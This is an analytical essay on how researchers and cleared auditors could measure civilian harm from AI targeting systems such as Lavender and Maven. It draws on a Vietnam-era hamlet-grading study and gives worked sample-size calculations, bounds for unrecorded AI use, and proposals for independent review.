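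Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, used the way the computer rounded hamlet scores. The computer scored each hamlet from 1 to 5 on 19 topics, rounded every score to a whole number, and then combined the rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one grade. In a simplified version with two topics, a hamlet scoring 4.7 and 4.49 gets a 5 and a 4, which combine to a B. A hamlet scoring 4.7 and 4.5 gets two 5s and an A. The two hamlets are nearly identical, but planners saw only the grades.

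The computer never printed or saved the exact scores. The researchers found the formula's probability tables in uncatalogued documents at Fort McNair in Washington, and the advisers' answers on computer tapes that survived because of a lawsuit involving IBM. They used these to recalculate each hamlet's exact score and its distance from the nearest cut-off.

In the quarter after grading, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a grade cut-off than for those just above it (95 percent interval about 2.7 to 8.1). The average share was 28 percent. Two checks suggest that the grade caused the difference. In the quarter before grading, the two groups had been bombed almost equally often. In 1969, when the computer calculated grades but nobody sent them to planners, a hamlet's position relative to the cut-off made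 no significant difference.

Dell and Querubin used the jump to estimate the effect of bombing and found that it strengthened the communist insurgency. Going from no strikes to the average level made a hamlet 27 percentage points more likely to be in a village with a local guerrilla squad and made the local government 25 percentage points less likely to collect taxes.

None of this measures targeting error. The grade described how secure a hamlet was, so a wrong grade is a different kind of error from a system misidentifying a person. The researchers also had no reliable count of civilian deaths. The official body count mixed civilians with insurgents, and Air Force records did not give the type of target for 71 percent of strikes in the sample. The estimate also covers only hamlets that planners bombed because of their grade, which excludes places they would have bombed anyway because they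 had good intelligence about an important target.

### Whether an AI threshold could work the same way

Lavender reportedly scored people, and the army chose a threshold above which they became targets. In principle, an auditor could compare people just above the threshold with people just below it. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and, within three months, 60 of those above the threshold and 20 of those below it die. Being flagged would then have caused about 40 deaths. If independent interviews showed that 30 percent of the people just above the threshold did not belong to an armed group, about 12 of the 40 would be misidentified people, assuming that strikes hit members and non-members equally often. The auditor could also compare deaths in the two groups' households, which would include bystanders.

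Casualty records would be unusually useful here because Gaza's Health Ministry lists the dead by name and age. An auditor could match those names to the army's scores, including those of people it never flagged.

Two features of AI targeting could spoil the design. Planners in Vietnam could not see the exact scores, but an officer using AI may see them and attack the highest-scoring people first. People just above the threshold would then be last in line to be attacked, and might die at nearly the same rate as people just below it. The reported threshold also moved, so a person could be below it one day and above it the next. The auditor would need each person's score and the threshold for every day.

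Even a perfect study would measure the error rate only for people near the threshold, where the software's classifications are least certain. That rate would probably be higher than the average for the whole list. Nobody outside the army could attempt the study now.

### How many strikes a study needs

A study also has to be large enough. For two equal groups, the usual formula is:

strikes per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

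Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of strikes that harm civilians in the two groups. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 14 to 20 percent, the required sample is 7.84 × 0.2804 ÷ 0.0036, or about 610 strikes in each group. The Somalia comparison, with 64 strikes before and 153 after, had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting such a rise.

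Missed deaths make the required sample much larger. If investigators find only half of the harmful strikes, a true rise from 14 to 20 percent looks like a rise from 7 to 10 percent. This halves the gap between the two rates, and the sample-size formula divides by the square of that gap.

| Share of harmful strikes that investigators find | Rates they observe | Strikes needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
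| 100% | 14% and 20% | About 610 |
| 75% | 10.5% and 15% | About 860 |
| 50% | 7% and 10% | About 1,350 |
| 25% | 3.5% and 5% | About 2,840 |

McNerney and colleagues write that air campaigns have an inherent problem detecting civilian harm, especially from strikes on buildings, so the lower rows are realistic for studies that rely on the military's own assessments.

Other factors also increase the number of strikes a study needs. With a comparison theatre, the study must estimate two before-and-after differences, each with its own random error, so detecting an extra rise of 6 percentage points would take about 1,140 strikes in each of four groups. Strikes in the same town tend to have similar results, so 20 strikes in one town provide less information than 20 in different towns. Misidentification is even harder to study because it is rarer. Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 percent of strikes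 would take about 2,300 strikes in each group.

A larger sample makes the estimate look more certain but does not correct the error that arises if the share of harm investigators find changes when the AI arrives. If 20 percent of strikes harm civilians both before and after, but investigators find 70 percent of those cases before and all of them after, the observed rate rises from 14 to 20 percent with no change in the true rate. A drop in the share found can also hide a real increase. If the true rate rises from 14 to 20 percent while the share found falls from 100 to 70 percent, the observed rate stays at 14 percent. Field teams could guard against this by investigating a random sample of strikes from each period equally thoroughly.

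### Upper and lower bounds when AI use is unknown

Even a military that opened all its files might not know which strikes used AI, but analysts can still calculate the highest and lowest values the effect could have. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 strikes, 300 are known to have used AI, 500 are known not to have, and 200 have no record either way. Civilians were harmed in 60 of the strikes with AI, 70 of those without, and 30 of those with no record.

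| Assumption about the 200 unrecorded strikes | Harm rate with AI | Harm rate without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 60 ÷ 300 = 20% | 70 ÷ 500 = 14% | +6 points |
| All 30 harmful ones used AI, and the 170 others did not | 90 ÷ 330 = 27% | 70 ÷ 670 = 10% | +17 points |
| The 170 harmless ones used AI, and the 30 harmful ones did not | 60 ÷ 470 = 13% | 100 ÷ 530 = 19% | −6 points |

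If the harm data are right, the true difference between the groups is between −6 and +17 percentage points. Only a fifth of the records are missing, but this range is still too wide to show whether strikes with AI were more or less dangerous. With just 50 unrecorded strikes, 8 of them harmful, the range would be about +2 to +9 points, and the direction would be clear.

If a military disclosed only how many strikes used AI, the bounds would be:

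- Fewest harmful strikes with AI = harmful strikes − strikes without AI (or zero, if that is negative)
- Most harmful strikes with AI = all harmful strikes (or all strikes with AI, if that is smaller)

Suppose outsiders know that 160 of 1,000 strikes were harmful and that AI was used in 400, but not which ones. The harm rate with AI could then be anything from 0 to 40 percent. If AI was used in 950, its harm rate must be between about 12 and 17 percent, but the rate for the other 50 strikes could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. As AI becomes more common, outsiders can estimate its harm rate more precisely but have fewer strikes without AI to compare it with. They cannot calculate even these ranges for Maven's early years because, according to Shabibi, the number of strikes it supported in Iraq and Syria is classified.

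### Why Iran leaves no comparison group

Maven supported almost all US strikes in the 2026 war, and strikes that bypassed this standard system are likely to be unusual, such as a pilot's response to a missile launcher that has just fired. Any difference in harm could come from those circumstances rather than from Maven. This may be a bigger obstacle than the small number of strikes without Maven, since about 270 of them, compared with a very large group of Maven-supported strikes, would be enough to detect the difference between 14 and 20 percent.

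Earlier wars are a poor comparison. According to CSIS, the 1,000 targets on the first day were ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System, so no earlier American campaign combined a similar pace with older methods.

Analysts could compare strikes that used AI in different ways, such as those where Maven recommended the target and those where it only displayed a target people had chosen. They could also compare target files based on recent evidence with those based on old evidence. These comparisons could show which uses of the software are most dangerous, but not whether fewer civilians would have died in the same war without it.

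Public information does not support even that much. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon's AI chief said the campaign had "leveraged" Maven, a word that could cover either kind of use. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted in the first weeks of the war that it was unclear how, and how much, US forces were using AI. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on Maven's performance in the war.

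### What a cleared auditor could do

An auditor with a security clearance could link the software's logs, the strike log and the assessments of harm, which outsiders cannot do. If the military had saved the original data and the software version, the auditor could also rerun the system with a different threshold and see what it would have recommended.

Another option is to have independent analysts review target files again without seeing the software's recommendation. The sample should include files that the software or an officer rejected, because a sample of approved targets cannot show how many real targets the system missed. The reviewers also need fresh evidence, because they would have approved the school in Minab too if they had looked only at its database entry.

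Random review would work even when AI supports every strike. Suppose staff have time for a second check on only 100 of 1,000 planned targets. If they choose the 100 by lottery and reject 5, about 5 percent of the whole list would probably fail the same check (95 percent interval about 2 to 11 percent). The lottery decides only which targets get extra scrutiny, and the army learns about the errors before anyone dies. The lottery might miss the riskiest targets, so staff would have to check those separately.

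Field investigation would be the expensive part. At two weeks of one person's time per site, 1,220 sites would take almost 50 person-years.

Militaries object that the necessary records would reveal intelligence sources and methods. That justifies withholding target files, but a study needs to publish only its definitions, its methods and the rates for each group. McNerney and colleagues took this approach, collecting casualty assessments, investigations and strike data from the Pentagon, interviewing more than 80 people and publishing their findings after a security review.

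An older precedent is the Joint Civilian Casualty Study, which General David Petraeus requested during the war in Afghanistan. Outsiders carried out the classified review, and Sarah Sewall and Lewis summarised it for the public. Lewis has argued that it succeeded where the military's own reviews had failed because it was independent and covered every potential incident over several years instead of just the latest one. It also compared how often different types of forces harmed civilians, and a study of AI would need a similar comparison.

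A more difficult objection is that the public would have to trust results it can't check. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, made this complaint on Duck of Minerva about Lewis's drone study. Without the data, outsiders couldn't tell how the study defined "civilian" or "casualty", or how it reached its explanation. Carpenter still thought there was good reason to believe the finding, because the Pentagon has little incentive to exaggerate the harm it causes. By the same reasoning, a secret study that found AI harmless would be much less convincing.

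Auditors could partly answer this by publishing their definitions and analysis plan before they see any results. *Rethinking the Drone War* (Lewis and Vavrichek 2016), for example, counts a person as a civilian if there is doubt. A second team with clearance could repeat the analysis, and both teams could report to Congress as well as to the Pentagon. CNA recommended an independent assessment of drone casualties that would go to both the legislature and the executive. Auditors' independence is limited when the military pays for the work and reviews the text. The Pentagon sponsored McNerney and colleagues' research, which was completed in February 2021 but not published until 2022.

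A security clearance would not help researchers if the military had never recorded its use of AI. A defence bill from the House Armed Services Committee would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that support target development and recommend attacks, according to Foreign Policy In Focus. To compare strikes made with and without AI, researchers would also need a record of which strikes those systems had supported.
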